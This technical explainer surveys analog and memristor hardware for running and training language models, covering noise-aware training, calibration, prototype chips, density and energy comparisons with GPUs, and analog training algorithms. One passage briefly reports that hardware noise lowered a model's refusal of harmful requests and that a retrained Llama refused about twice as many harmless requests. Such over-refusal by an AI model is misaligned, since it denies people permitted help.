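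The result shows that a transformer can work despite all the errors of a physical chip at once, including some that simulations may leave out. But Qwen3 0.6B has about 85 times as many weights as ALBERT, and ALBERT's tasks don't require long generated answers, which the errors degraded most in the simulations by Wu and colleagues.

### Training a model to tolerate noise

Noise-aware training adds random errors to the weights in each forward pass, so the model learns to give good answers despite them. In *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023) showed in simulation that this training could restore the full accuracy of many networks, including transformers.

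Büchel and colleagues at IBM extended the method to larger language models without the original training data. They had each model generate 20 billion tokens of text. They then trained a copy on this text to reproduce the original's probabilities for each token, while adding noise and rounding the inputs and outputs to 8 bits. They also limited the largest weights, which helped more than the noise did because the other weights could then use more of the devices' conductance range.

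They tested the models by simulating the noise measured on IBM's 64-core chip. The average in the table covers nine benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Test | Original, digital at 16 bits | Original with analog noise | Retrained with analog noise | Retrained, digital at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, average | 70.0% | 62.0% | 66.2% | 66.6% |
| Phi-3-mini, GSM8K | 79.9% | 58.5% | 71.4% | 71.3% |
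| Llama 3.2 1B, average | 45.5% | 35.7% | 40.9% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 45.8% | 22.6% | 30.8% | 32.2% |

Retraining recovered about half of the average loss. The true benefit is somewhat larger, because the results for the retrained analog models also include errors from 8-bit converters, which the second column leaves out. The last column shows that a digital chip using 4-bit weights would do about as well as the noisy array, so 4-bit digital hardware is the fair comparison.

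Noise also reduced the share of harmful requests that the original Phi-3-mini refused, from 82% to 73%. The retrained version refused 81% with noise. The retrained Llama model was more cautious in general and refused about twice as many harmless requests as the original.

Retraining Phi-3-mini took about 230 hours on 96 older V100 GPUs, or 22,000 GPU-hours, and used less than 1% as many tokens as its original training. For Kimi K2, 20 billion tokens would be 0.13% of the original 15.5 trillion. A large developer could easily afford that, though it would need a cluster big enough to hold the model's full training state. Twenty billion tokens might not be enough, however, because Kimi K2 is much larger than Phi-3-mini, which has only 3.8 billion parameters.

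Low-rank adapters reduce the resources needed for training by training only a small addition to each weight matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the addition could be the product of a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix, which together have less than 1% as many weights. In *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing using low-rank adapters*, IBM researchers kept the analog weights fixed and used such adapters. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) applied a related method to models with up to 8 billion parameters and improved the models' predictions under noise.

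### Calibration without retraining

In *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, Karfakis and Gupta (2026) changed how the arrays represent each calculation without changing what the model computes. They first subtract each input's average value, which they measure beforehand, so the array doesn't have to process it. Digital circuits add the average's known contribution back later.

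They then rotate the numbers to spread large values over several columns. For example, one rotation turns the outputs (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, −4). The largest value is now half as big, so the converter can use a narrower range with finer steps. After conversion, digital circuits reverse the rotation and recover (8, 0, 0, 0). Building the rotation into the stored weights also makes the largest weights smaller, which reduces the effect of device errors.

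The 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 averaged 74.4% on four benchmarks in digital form, but 27.0% in a simulation of resistive RAM with 6-bit converters one day after programming. Calibration raised the simulated score to 72.2%. Smaller models remained further below their digital scores after calibration. Under conditions that reproduced IBM's tests, Phi-3-mini scored 78.4% with calibration, close to the 79.7% of its noise-trained version. Llama 3.2 1B scored 42.8% with calibration, compared with 45.5% for its noise-trained version.

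Calibration needs sample data but no training, and it adds less than 1% to the number of operations. It is the least demanding remedy for large models and seems to work better as they grow. But all four benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, which don't measure whether a calibrated model can complete a long chain of reasoning.

### High precision from low-precision devices

Ordinary bit slicing assigns each device a fixed part of a number in advance, so an error in the most important slice remains. *Programming memristor arrays with arbitrarily high precision for analog computing* (Song et al., 2024) uses later devices to correct the errors of earlier ones. If a weight should be 0.7342 but the first device settles at 0.71, the circuit measures the remaining 0.0242 and assigns it to a second device, whose output counts for a tenth as much. The second device should therefore hold 0.242. If it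 settles at 0.25, the pair represents 0.71 + 0.025 = 0.735, which reduces the error to 0.0008. More devices can reduce it further.

The team used this method to solve partial differential equations with errors below 10⁻¹⁵, according to a *Science* summary quoted in *Increasing precision of large vector-matrix multiplication by in-memory computation* (2024). USC Viterbi (2024), the engineering school involved, acknowledges that TetraMem, which developed the memristor chips, helped fund the research.

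Each correction needs another device and more circuitry for every weight. It also corrects only the error present when the circuit measured it. If the first device in the example later drifts by 1%, the new error of 0.0071 is almost nine times the error that remained after correction.

In a 2025 *Nature Electronics* paper, a Peking University team used resistive RAM chips to solve matrix equations by making a rough guess, measuring how far off it is, and correcting it. Suppose an imprecise analog circuit solving 3x = 7 multiplies by 0.3 instead of dividing by 3. Its first answer is 2.1. Since 3 × 2.1 = 6.3, it is short by 0.7, and multiplying that by 0.3 gives a correction of 0.21. The next answers are 2.31 and 2.331, each with a tenth of the previous error. The team solved equations with 16 × 16 matrices to 24-bit precision, using devices that store only 3 bits each.

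The method needs accurate multiplication to check each guess, which the team achieved by combining several devices per number. It is much less useful for language models, whose main computation is multiplication, because checking a product takes as much work as computing it accurately. Both methods suit scientific computing better, because language models can tolerate errors that would ruin the solution of a differential equation.

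### What remains of the energy advantage?

In the simulation by Wu and colleagues, memristors without noise used 0.03 J on MATH-500, about a 48th of the GPU's energy. With noise, the energy advantage depended on how much accuracy the user would give up. At σ = 0.01, it was still 24-fold, but the score fell by 11 points. For the larger Qwen3 1.7B at σ = 0.02, making four copies of the first quarter of the layers gave a 15-fold advantage and increased the chip area by 72%. The model scored 53.8%, compared with 74.0% on the GPU.

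A GPU would also save energy by using 4-bit weights, because moving a 4-bit weight takes about a quarter of the energy of moving a 16-bit one. If the GPU's total energy use fell by the same factor, the 15-fold advantage would shrink to less than 4-fold.

Keeping attention digital protects accuracy but limits the energy saved on long texts. Suppose crossbars cut the energy of multiplying by fixed weights 48-fold, while attention uses as much energy per operation as before. For a model as wide as GPT-3 with standard attention, total energy would then fall about 21-fold with 2,048 tokens, but only about 1.6-fold with 128,000.

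## What have memristor and other analog chips achieved?

Analog chips have run small neural networks with accuracy within a few percentage points of the digital versions. The largest hold tens of millions of weights, less than a ten-thousandth of what a trillion-parameter model needs. In 2026 IBM and Micron showed that stacked flash can hold analog weights 50 to 75 times as densely as IBM's phase-change chips, but uses more energy per operation. Claims that analog hardware beats GPUs by factors of hundreds or thousands usually depend on simulations, old GPUs or unusually favourable tasks.

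### The first large chips

NeuRRAM, a resistive RAM chip that Wan and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2022, has about 3 million devices across 48 cores. It uses two devices per weight, so it can store about 1.5 million weights. It recognised 99.0% of handwritten digits and 85.7% of the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as ships and dogs. Software with 4-bit weights did about as well.

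IBM followed in 2023 with two phase-change chips, both made in a 14-nanometre process. One has 34 arrays and holds 8.9 million weights, with four devices per weight. IBM spread a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights across five of these chips, and the network's accuracy fell by 0.9 points. The other chip has 64 cores and holds 4.2 million weights. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 0.86 points, and Büchel and colleagues used its measured noise to simulate language models.

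*Memristive In‐Memory Object Detection with 128 Mb C‐Doped Ge2Sb2Te5 PCM Chip* describes a larger phase-change memory, with 128 megabits, for finding objects in images. Models for this task usually take up about 100 megabits, whereas a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight takes up 4 million megabits.

### IBM and Micron's flash macro

Flash makers stack memory cells in many layers, so flash stores far more data per square millimetre than a flat array does. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of such a stack for analog multiplication. Engineers at IBM and Micron built a macro, a block that could be repeated to make a larger chip, by bonding a 14-nanometre logic die onto a flash wafer. Copper pads a few micrometres wide connect the two. The flash stores the weights, and the logic die contains the input drivers and converters.

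Each of the macro's four flash arrays has 1,024 row wires and 512 column wires. A weight uses two rows and two columns, and therefore four devices. The two columns allow for negative weights, as in other crossbars, and the two rows allow for negative inputs. Two of the four devices hold the weight, and the other two conduct as little as possible. One tier of one array therefore stores 512 × 256 = 131,072 weights, and the macro's total is

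131,072 weights × 48 tiers × 4 arrays ≈ 25.2 million

The paper gives this as 24 million weights, at a density of 4.8 million per mm², because it uses "million" to mean 1,048,576. In ordinary millions, the density is 5.0 million per mm².

To program the macro, the engineers erase a block of flash and then set the devices one by one to one of 16 levels. Programming flash takes high voltages, so they disconnect the logic die from the affected wires while they do it. To multiply, the macro selects a single tier in each array. The other 47 wait, so each multiplication uses only a 48th of the stored weights. It takes 360 nanoseconds, which gives a peak speed of

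4 arrays × 131,072 weights × 2 operations / 360 nanoseconds ≈ 2.9 trillion operations per second

Each column has its own converter, which repeatedly lets the current fill a small capacitor, empties it, and counts the fills. The macro feeds in an 8-bit input in slices, starting with the most important bit, and any charge left in the capacitor at the end of a slice normally goes uncounted. For example, if the first slice fills the capacitor 10.7 times and the next, half as long, fills it 5.4 times, the converter counts 10 and then 5, for a total of 15 instead of 16.1. If the circuit keeps the leftover 0.7, the second slice brings the capacitor to 6.1 fills and the total to 16. Keeping the leftover charge clearly reduced the measured error.

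The remaining errors are about as large as those of a digital circuit whose weights have between 3 and 4 bits. This is slightly less precise than 4-bit digital hardware, which is the fair comparison for language models. The noise was fairly constant across the measured tiers, so devices deep in the stack seem to work about as well as the others.

The team then loaded an image-recognition network with 11 million weights. The macro did all the multiplications by those weights, and software did the rest of the computation.

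| Test | Digital accuracy | Accuracy with the flash macro | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 96.39% | 95.96% | 0.43 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 79.80% | 76.57% | 3.23 points |

Accuracy fell more on the harder CIFAR-100 test, where the share of images the network misclassified rose from 20.2% to 23.4%. The paper doesn't report accuracy for the weeks or months after programming, when some charge will have leaked from the flash.

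The next table gives the main figures, in thousands and millions, from Narayanan and colleagues' comparison of their macro with earlier chips. The TOPS/W figures cover the arrays and the circuits next to them, with 8-bit inputs.

| Chip | Memory | Weights | Weights per mm² | TOPS/W | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM and Micron, 2026 | Stacked flash | 25.2 million | 5,000,000 | 4.2 | 0.43 points (CIFAR-10) |
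| Mythic, 2022 | Flat flash | 80 million | 420,000 | 5.2 | Not given |
| IBM, 64 cores, 2023 | Phase-change | 4.2 million | 103,000 | 9.8 | 0.86 points (CIFAR-10) |
| IBM, 34 arrays, 2023 | Phase-change | 8.9 million | 67,000 | 20 | 0.9 points (speech) |
| Resistive RAM macro, 2025 | Resistive RAM | 66,000 | 4,000 | 20.7 | 1.6 points (digits) |

One density in the table, for the 64-core chip, differs from the paper's. The paper lists about 28,000 weights per mm², which seems to be based on the area of the whole chip. To match the other chips, the table uses only the area of the parts that do the multiplications, which the paper gives as 40.7 mm².

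The flash macro has by far the highest density, but Mythic, a company in Texas, put three times as many weights on one chip four years earlier. The macro also has the lowest energy efficiency of the five. A digital SRAM macro in the same comparison reaches 62.8 TOPS/W with more precise 8-bit weights, although that figure excludes the energy used to reload them. The flash macro's advantage is therefore that it could hold a large model, not its energy efficiency.

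### How much silicon would a trillion weights need?

At the flash macro's density, a trillion weights need

10¹² weights / 5.03 million per mm² ≈ 199,000 mm²

or about 0.2 m². The table repeats the calculation for the other chips. It assumes standard wafers 300 mm across, with no losses at the edges or from defects.

| Technology | Area for a trillion weights | Wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked flash (IBM and Micron) | 0.2 m² | 2.8 |
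| Flat flash (Mythic) | 2.4 m² | 34 |
| Phase-change (IBM, 64 cores) | 9.7 m² | 137 |
| Phase-change (IBM, 34 arrays) | 14.9 m² | 210 |
| Resistive RAM macro | 252 m² | 3,560 |

The resistive RAM figure is unfairly high, because that macro used an old 65-nanometre process and its memory filled less than 7% of its area. But phase-change memory at its 2023 density is impractical for a model of this size. The flash design's three wafers of logic are realistic for one machine, and fewer than the 12 whole-wafer processors that Cerebras would need to hold the same weights in SRAM. But the flash design also needs a memory wafer for every logic wafer, which brings its total to nearly six.

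The macro's density is based on an estimated area of 5 mm², which counts only the circuits the macro needs, because the test chip was larger and included extra pads and reused circuits. Future versions could be denser, since the flash devices take up only about 0.25 mm² of that area and the team expects to shrink the logic by removing calibration circuits and unused operating modes. If the logic could fit within the area of the flash, a trillion weights would need about 10,000 mm², a seventh of a wafer. That is a lower limit for 48 tiers, and it is hard to approach because every column needs converters.

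More tiers would increase the density without adding converters, but would not make the chip faster. A machine with a trillion weights would need 48 multiplications in a row to use all of them once, which takes 17 microseconds. If every macro were always busy and communication took no time, the machine could produce at most about 58,000 tokens a second across all users. For a single user, the idle tiers matter little, because a model's layers have to run one after another anyway. A mixture-of-experts model should also suit the design, because most of its weights are unused at any moment.

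### The memristor chips of 2026

In July 2026, SK hynix, the Californian start-up TetraMem and researchers from the University of Southern California reported a memristor chip in the journal *Advanced Intelligent Systems*. According to *SK하이닉스, HBM 이후 '메모리 연산' 기술 검증* (박, 2026), SK hynix contributed the memory devices and the manufacturing process, and TetraMem designed the circuits. The chip uses a 65-nanometre process and reaches 21.3 TOPS/W at 100 MHz.

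Efficiency falls as speed rises, to 11.9 TOPS/W at 400 MHz, according to 快科技's *65nm做AI芯片能效远超A100！SK海力士这次玩大了* (2026). The peak speed is 2.54 trillion operations per second, about a sixteenth of what Microsoft requires for its Copilot+ laptops.

The chip has ten processing units. TetraMem's earlier MX100 kit also had ten, each with an array of 248 × 256 memristors, according to *Hardware-Algorithm Co-Design for Hyperdimensional Computing Based on Memristive System-on-Chip* (2025). If the new arrays are the same size, the chip has about 635,000 memristors. One unit has diagonal wiring for depthwise convolution, which applies a separate small filter to each channel of an image. Small vision networks use this operation to save arithmetic, but it would leave most of the memristors in an ordinary crossbar unused. The diagonal wiring lets the unit apply 28 filters of 3 × 3 weights at once.

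Each memristor could be set to only about 2 bits of precision. Adding a second array to correct the errors of the first raised this to about 4 bits.

Shilov (2026) reports in *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency* that the test network had only about 36,000 parameters. It identified whether a photograph showed a person with 80.36% accuracy, about the same as the 4-bit version in software. Guessing would be right about half the time. Four of the ten units were idle during the test, and the paper does not give a measured speed for the full chip.

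TetraMem's next chips are larger. Peddie (2026), in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*, reports that the company taped out the MLX300 in October. It is designed to hold up to 64 million 4-bit parameters for audio, vision and small language models. The company is targeting an efficiency of more than 50 to 80 TOPS/W, but had not yet received the chip from the factory. Holding a trillion weights would take 15,625 MLX300 chips.

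Chik (2026), in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'*, reported that a chip from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences can reconstruct the surface of a brain in less than half a second. The chip runs a neural dynamical system, in which a neural network computes how quickly a shape should change and a solver applies the change in small steps. After each step, the solver estimates its error and adjusts the size of the next step. The chip uses the drift of phase-change devices, normally a source of error, as part of the calculation.

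The paper, *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026), makes two comparisons:

| Compared with | Speed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| The best dedicated chips for this kind of calculation | 3.8 to 36 times as fast | 12 to 25 times less |
| NVIDIA's A100 GPU | 50 to 478 times as fast | Not given |

The comparison with the A100 combines hardware measurements with simulations. One iteration takes 2.12 milliseconds. The arrays cover 0.28 mm² and run at 50 MHz, according to Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026). Despite that title, the results compare the chip only with other chips.

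The speedup is probably real for this task, because a long chain of small steps, each depending on the one before, leaves most of a GPU idle. Decoding in a large model is also sequential, but each step needs billions of weights, and the result doesn't show that the chip could store or multiply that many.

### Why headline ratios mislead

Many of the large gains reported over GPUs apply to only one part of a computation. For example, *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models*, by Leroux and colleagues (2025), describes a design that holds the KV cache in gain cells, which store values as electric charge. Gain cells are not memristors, but they allow the fast, frequent rewriting that a KV cache requires. Leroux and colleagues estimated that the design would cut the time for attention by up to two orders of magnitude compared with GPUs,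 and the energy by up to four. With adapted training, a simulated model performed about as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

A ten-thousandfold saving on attention improves the whole model's efficiency by less, because the fixed weights also use energy. The smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768 and reads up to 1,024 tokens. At that length, by the n/6d formula, attention takes 1,024 / (6 × 768) = 0.22 times as much arithmetic as the fixed weights, or 18% of the total. If every operation used the same energy, eliminating attention's energy use would save 18%, making the whole model only 1.2 times as efficient.

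With a model as wide as GPT-3 and 128,000 tokens of text, attention's share would be 63%, and the gain would be 2.7-fold. The gain would be larger on a GPU with big batches, where reading the caches takes a larger share of the energy. It depends far more on the workload than on whether the circuit saves a factor of 100 or 10,000.

There is a similar gap between the efficiency of an array and that of a whole chip. IBM's 34-array phase-change chip reaches 20 TOPS/W in the comparison above, but IBM reported a sustained 12.4 TOPS/W for the whole chip, which also moves data between arrays. Neither figure includes the energy used by the rest of a computer.

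Simulated designs can be much larger than the chips built so far. Chong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHIPSMORE*, simulated a system that combines analog resistive RAM with digital SRAM and runs Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. The system reached up to 27 times the energy efficiency and up to 2.38 times the throughput of an H100. The simulation models the hardware cycle by cycle and includes the KV cache, so it is more complete than an estimate for a single array. But nobody has yet built resistive RAM arrays on that scale, and the model has nearly 300 times as many weights as IBM and Micron's macro can hold. A simulation also includes only the errors and delays that its designers know about.

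The comparison also depends on the choice of GPU. The SK hynix and TetraMem paper reports that its chip is an order of magnitude more efficient than an A100 working at 8 bits, a claim Shilov calls "largely unsubstantiated". The table compares the memristor chip's 21.3 TOPS/W with the peak speed of each of three GPUs divided by its maximum power.

| GPU | Peak, trillions of operations per second | Maximum power | TOPS/W | Memristor chip's advantage |
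|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020), 8 bits | 624 | 400 W | 1.6 | 14-fold |
| H100 (2022), 8 bits | 2,000 | 700 W | 2.9 | 7.5-fold |
| GB200 chip (2024), 4 bits | 10,000 | 1,200 W | 8.3 | 2.6-fold |

The last row is the fairest comparison of the three, because the memristor chip's weights are also accurate to about 4 bits. Using Dally's figure of about 9 TOPS/W for the H100 would make the memristor chip's advantage even smaller. NVIDIA's digital test chip, at 95.6 TOPS/W, is more than four times as efficient as the memristor chip, but it was made with a much newer manufacturing process. A memristor chip made with a newer process should improve too, though its converters will shrink less than digital logic does.

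These ratios use peak speeds, but GPUs run far below their peak when decoding for a single user. In that case, a chip that never moves its weights could have far more than a 2.6-fold advantage. A network with 36,000 parameters is too small to test this, because its weights would easily fit in a GPU's on-chip memory.

### From prototype to volume production

IBM and Micron's prototype avoided several problems that a product would have to solve. The team bonded individual logic dies to the flash wafer, then tested them to find ones that worked. Bonding whole wafers is a mature process with good yields, but the logic and memory must repeat at exactly the same spacing. A programmable chip outside the macro read out the results, and software did everything except the multiplications. A language model would also need digital circuits for attention, memory for the KV cache, and a fast network between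 thousands of macros.

Programming could be slow too. If setting one device takes 100 microseconds, setting the 50 million devices that hold the macro's weights one at a time takes about 84 minutes. Many macros could be programmed at once, so a large machine wouldn't have to take much longer, but testing each chip for over an hour is expensive for a factory. An operator would also have to wait that long each time the model changed.

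TetraMem has fallen behind schedule. Halfhill's *TetraMem Touts In-Memory DLA* described plans for small-volume production in 2024. In 2026, TetraMem announced that its 22-nanometre MLX200 had passed initial tests. It planned to ship evaluation kits in the second half of that year so that customers could try the chip before deciding whether to design a product around it. However, the MLX200 is made with a commercial TSMC process, which removes one common obstacle for new kinds of memory.

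Mythic got further, with a chip that could hold 80 million weights and was meant for cameras and other low-power devices. But the company ran out of money in late 2022, before it had significant sales. It restarted in 2023 with $13 million from investors and raised another $125 million in December 2025. Small devices are a natural first market for analog chips, but analog chips compete there with cheap digital chips that keep improving.

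Phase-change memory has been mass-produced once, as ordinary digital storage. Intel and Micron announced the technology in 2015, and Intel sold it under the name Optane from 2017. It was faster than flash and cheaper than DRAM, and kept its data without power. But it never sold in large enough quantities to bring its cost down. Micron left the business in 2021, and Intel began to close its own in 2022, writing off $559 million of inventory. A new memory for AI would face the same problem, because flash and DRAM are cheap largely because they are made in enormous volumes. IBM and Micron's design has an advantage because it builds on a kind of memory that Micron already makes in quantity, although the prototype used a custom flash wafer.

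## Could memristors train large models as well as run them?

Memristors are unlikely to train large models soon. A crossbar can in principle carry out every step of training, but real memristors change by uneven amounts and wear out. The largest network trained on analog hardware so far has about 205,000 weights, and the largest trained in simulation has 124 million. Chips that only run models could still help with training by making it cheaper to generate practice attempts and training text.

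### Three operations on one array

Training repeats three operations in every layer. The forward pass multiplies the inputs by the weights, as in inference. The backward pass sends corrections through the same weights in the opposite direction, which means multiplying by the transposed matrix, with rows and columns exchanged. The update then changes every weight a little:

change in the weight at row i, column j = η × x_i × δ_j

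Here x_i is the input on row i, δ_j is the correction that output j needs, and η is the learning rate.

One crossbar can do both multiplications if its circuits can also apply voltages to the columns and read currents from the rows, as Gokmen (2021) describes in *Enabling Training of Neural Networks on Noisy Hardware*. In the two-by-two example, 0.1 and 0.2 V on the rows produced 7 and 10 µA in the columns. The same voltages on the columns produce 10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.2 = 5 µA in row 1 and 30 × 0.1 + 40 × 0.2 = 11 µA in row 2.

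The update is an outer product, because it multiplies every input by every correction. The array does this by sending random pulses along each row, with more pulses for a larger input, and along each column, with more for a larger correction. A device changes only when pulses from its row and column overlap, because a single pulse is too weak. If a row pulses in half of the time slots and a column in a fifth, they overlap in about a tenth, so the number of times the device changes is proportional to the product of the input and the correction.

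All the devices change at once, which saves a lot of time. Rasch, Carta and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Fast and robust analog in-memory deep neural network training* that one such update takes about 31 nanoseconds in a 512 × 512 array. A digital processor shared among four arrays would need about 3,000 nanoseconds for the same update.

### Uneven steps, and too few of them

Most devices respond less to each pulse as they approach the end of their range. Suppose a device has a range of −1 to 1, and each pulse moves it a tenth of the remaining distance towards one end. From 0.5, a pulse up takes it to 0.55, and a pulse down takes it to 0.395. The two pulses should have cancelled, but they leave the device 0.105 lower than it started. Repeated pairs of pulses move it towards its symmetry point, where steps up and down are equal.

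A well-trained weight receives many pulses in both directions, so this drift pulls it away from its best value. Gokmen and Haensch (2020) showed in *Algorithm for Training Neural Networks on Resistive Device Arrays* that uneven steps effectively add an unintended term to the error that training minimizes. Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Towards Exact Gradient-Based Training on Analog In-Memory Computing* that ordinary gradient descent on such devices can't get below a certain error, no matter how long training runs.

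Phase-change devices are even less symmetric. Their conductance rises gradually with repeated pulses but falls abruptly.

The steps can also be too large. In a transformer of about 124 million parameters, a typical starting weight is around 0.02, and the Adam optimizer changes it by roughly 0.0006 per update at the highest learning rate. If a device covers weights from −0.06 to 0.06 in 21 steps, each step is about 0.006, ten times larger than Adam's update. Late in training, when the learning rate has fallen to a tenth of its peak, each step is about a hundred times larger than the update.

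### How many writes would a large run need?

Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens. With batches of 4 million tokens, the size used for Falcon-180B, that would take 3.75 million updates. An array that applied an outer product after every token would need 15 trillion updates.

Published endurance figures vary enormously. *Pr1–x Ca x MnO3‑Based Memristive Heterostructures*, a review of one family of memristors, attributes much of the variation to how researchers test the devices. Some academic groups claim up to 10¹⁵ cycles for single resistive RAM devices, while commercial memory offers about 10⁶ because a whole block has to keep working. For phase-change memory, *Multi-Level Neuromorphic Devices Built on Emerging Ferroic Materials* gives 10⁶ to 10⁸ writes.

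| | Writes per device |
|---|---|
| Needed with one pulse per batch | 3.75 × 10⁶ |
| Needed with one pulse per token | 1.5 × 10¹³ |
| Commercial resistive RAM | About 10⁶ |
| Phase-change memory | 10⁶–10⁸ |
| Resistive RAM, highest claim for single devices | 10¹⁵ |

The comparison is rough because endurance tests usually count full switches between high and low resistance, and a small training pulse probably causes less wear. Even so, no memristor on the market could withstand an update after every token, and updating once per batch is borderline.

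The energy used for writing also depends on how often the weights are updated. *Current Opinions on Memristor-Accelerated Machine Learning Hardware* (2025) lists write energy and endurance as obstacles to training. At 100 picojoules per write, the upper figure for phase-change memory, sending one pulse per token to each of Apertus's 70 billion weights would take 29 GWh, about six times the energy of the whole original training run. With one pulse per batch, the total for the run would be about 7 kWh, a negligible amount.

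### The Tiki-Taka algorithms

Gokmen and Haensch's remedy, called Tiki-Taka, uses the drift instead of fighting it. It collects the updates in a separate array. Random updates in that array fade away as the devices return to their symmetry points, while a consistent trend remains visible. The second version works as follows:

1. The gradient array adds up the outer products, one example at a time.
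2. Every few examples, the circuit reads one row of this array and subtracts reference values, which represent the devices' symmetry points.
3. Digital memory adds the result to a running total for each weight.
4. When a total passes a threshold, the circuit sends one pulse to that weight in the main array and resets the total.

The method stays fast because the digital circuits handle one row at a time instead of the whole matrix. But Rasch and colleagues found that it becomes much less accurate when the reference values are off by 5% of the device's range, and programming errors in resistive RAM are typically 5–10%.

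Their first fix is to reverse the sign of the incoming updates from time to time. Suppose the true signal is 3 and the reference error adds 2. The circuit normally reads 5, but reads −3 + 2 = −1 when the sign is reversed. It flips the second reading back to 1, and the two readings average to the correct 3. This version tolerates reference errors of up to about 25%. A second algorithm, AGAD, estimates the references from recent readings and needs no reference array. With AGAD, an update takes about 62 nanoseconds, still nearly 50 times as fast as the digital method.

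In simulations with devices of only about 20 levels, both algorithms came close to digital accuracy on three networks with at most 235,000 weights. A short test on a vision transformer with 4.3 million weights gave similar results. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (2025) handles devices with few levels differently, by spreading each weight over several arrays.

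Wear remains a problem. In one simulated network, the busiest device in the gradient array received 0.5 to 4 pulses per training example, and the busiest in the main array received 0.0002 to 0.0004. At these rates, training on 15 trillion tokens would require 3 to 6 billion writes to the busiest device in the main array, and about ten thousand times as many to its counterpart in the gradient array. Capacitors could serve as the gradient array in AGAD, since they don't wear out in this way and the array only has to hold its values briefly.

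### Keeping a precise digital copy

A more cautious approach is to compute the weight updates digitally and use the crossbar only for the forward and backward passes. The updates for each weight accumulate in digital memory, and the device receives a pulse only when their total reaches the size of one device step.

Nandakumar, Le Gallo and colleagues tested this on a phase-change chip in *Mixed-Precision Deep Learning Based on Computational Memory* (2020). They trained a network with 198,760 weights, each stored in two devices, to recognise handwritten digits. Software did the multiplications, using conductances read from the chip. The network reached 97.73% accuracy, compared with 98.30% for fully digital training. In a simulation that applied each update directly to the devices, accuracy was 83%. Adding up the changes before applying them also cut device updates more than a thousandfold.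 The trained network lost only 0.3% of its accuracy in over a month.

They estimated that a complete chip would use 172 times less energy than a 32-bit digital design and 22 times less than a design with 4-bit weights. But the network learned from one image at a time, so the digital chips had to fetch the weights again for each image. In a large training run, each read of the weights serves thousands of tokens, so there is much less data movement to save.

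The digital update also limits the gain. Computing the weight changes takes 2 of the 6 FLOP per parameter per token in the training rule. If this third stays digital and every digital operation uses the same energy, even analog multiplication that used no energy would cut the total only threefold. In Nandakumar and colleagues' design, the update used 62 of the 83 nanojoules per image.

Moving the update into the array would remove this limit, but Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Making Analog Training Scale* that this needs too much precision. The contributions from different tokens mostly cancel. If two contributions are +10.0 and −9.9, their sum is 0.1, and a 1% error in either one is about as large as that sum.

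### Devices with finer steps

Electrochemical RAM (ECRAM) works somewhat like a tiny battery. A third terminal moves ions into or out of a channel, changing the channel's conductance in many small steps. Wu and colleagues used models of several measured devices to simulate training a small transformer to predict Shakespeare's text character by character. The table shows the results for an eight-layer network, with updates computed digitally.

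| Device | Steps across its range | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Digital training | – | 1.84 |
| ECRAM, lithium-ion | 1,000 | 1.86 |
| Capacitor | 400 | 1.87 |
| ECRAM, metal-oxide | 7,089 | 1.88 |
| Resistive RAM array, improved material | 21 | 2.04 |
| Resistive RAM array, standard hafnium oxide | 4 | 2.27 |
| Phase-change memory | 200 | 2.79 |

The small differences between the top results mean little because each comes from a single run. More steps don't guarantee better training, since phase-change memory had 200 and did worst. ECRAM and capacitors came closest to digital training, but neither is a memristor in the sense used here, because ECRAM has three terminals and a capacitor stores charge. Resistive RAM is improving. *Analog Resistive Switching Devices for Training Deep Neural Networks* (Stecconi, Bragaglia and colleagues, 2024) describes a device for Tiki-Taka with more than 30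 levels and a symmetry point only 5% from the centre of its range.

### Changing only a small part of the model

Wear matters much less if most weights never change. *Efficient Calibration for RRAM-based In-Memory Computing using DoRA* (2025) leaves the model's weights in resistive RAM and trains a small set of extra weights in SRAM. Recalibrating the memristors would take 2,400 writes each time, so devices that last 10⁸ writes would survive about 42,000 calibrations. SRAM has practically no write limit, and writing to it is about 100 times as fast.

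Zheng, Wang and colleagues also avoid the backward pass in *Heterogeneous Compute-in-Memory Fabrics for Efficient, Scalable Edge Inference and Learning*. Their design shifts all the weights slightly in a random direction, measures how the error changes, and then moves the weights forwards or backwards along that direction to reduce the error. It keeps the base weights in resistive RAM and stores the changes in a form of DRAM. The method needs little memory, but with billions of weights, testing one random direction gives far less information about how to improve them than a true gradient would. Both methods can adapt a trained model, but somebody still has to train that model first.

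### How far are the experiments from a large model?

The best-known learning chip comes from Tsinghua University. *Edge learning using a fully integrated neuro-inspired memristor chip* (*Science*, 2023) describes the chip, which adjusts many conductances in parallel using a scheme meant to work for any type of memristor. It is meant to let small devices adapt to their owners and surroundings. Bela reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the chip was still at the laboratory stage.

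Analog arrays can also support second-order training, which measures how quickly the slope of the error changes and uses this curvature to choose better weight updates. Second-order methods have to invert a matrix, which is slow on digital hardware. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *First Demonstration of Second-order Training of Deep Neural Networks*, used resistive RAM to do the inversion in a single step. Their two-layer network for recognising handwritten letters needed 26% fewer passes through the data than gradient descent with momentum, and 61% fewer than Adam. On a larger task, they report 5.88 times the throughput and 6.9 times the energy efficiency of digital processors using the same method.

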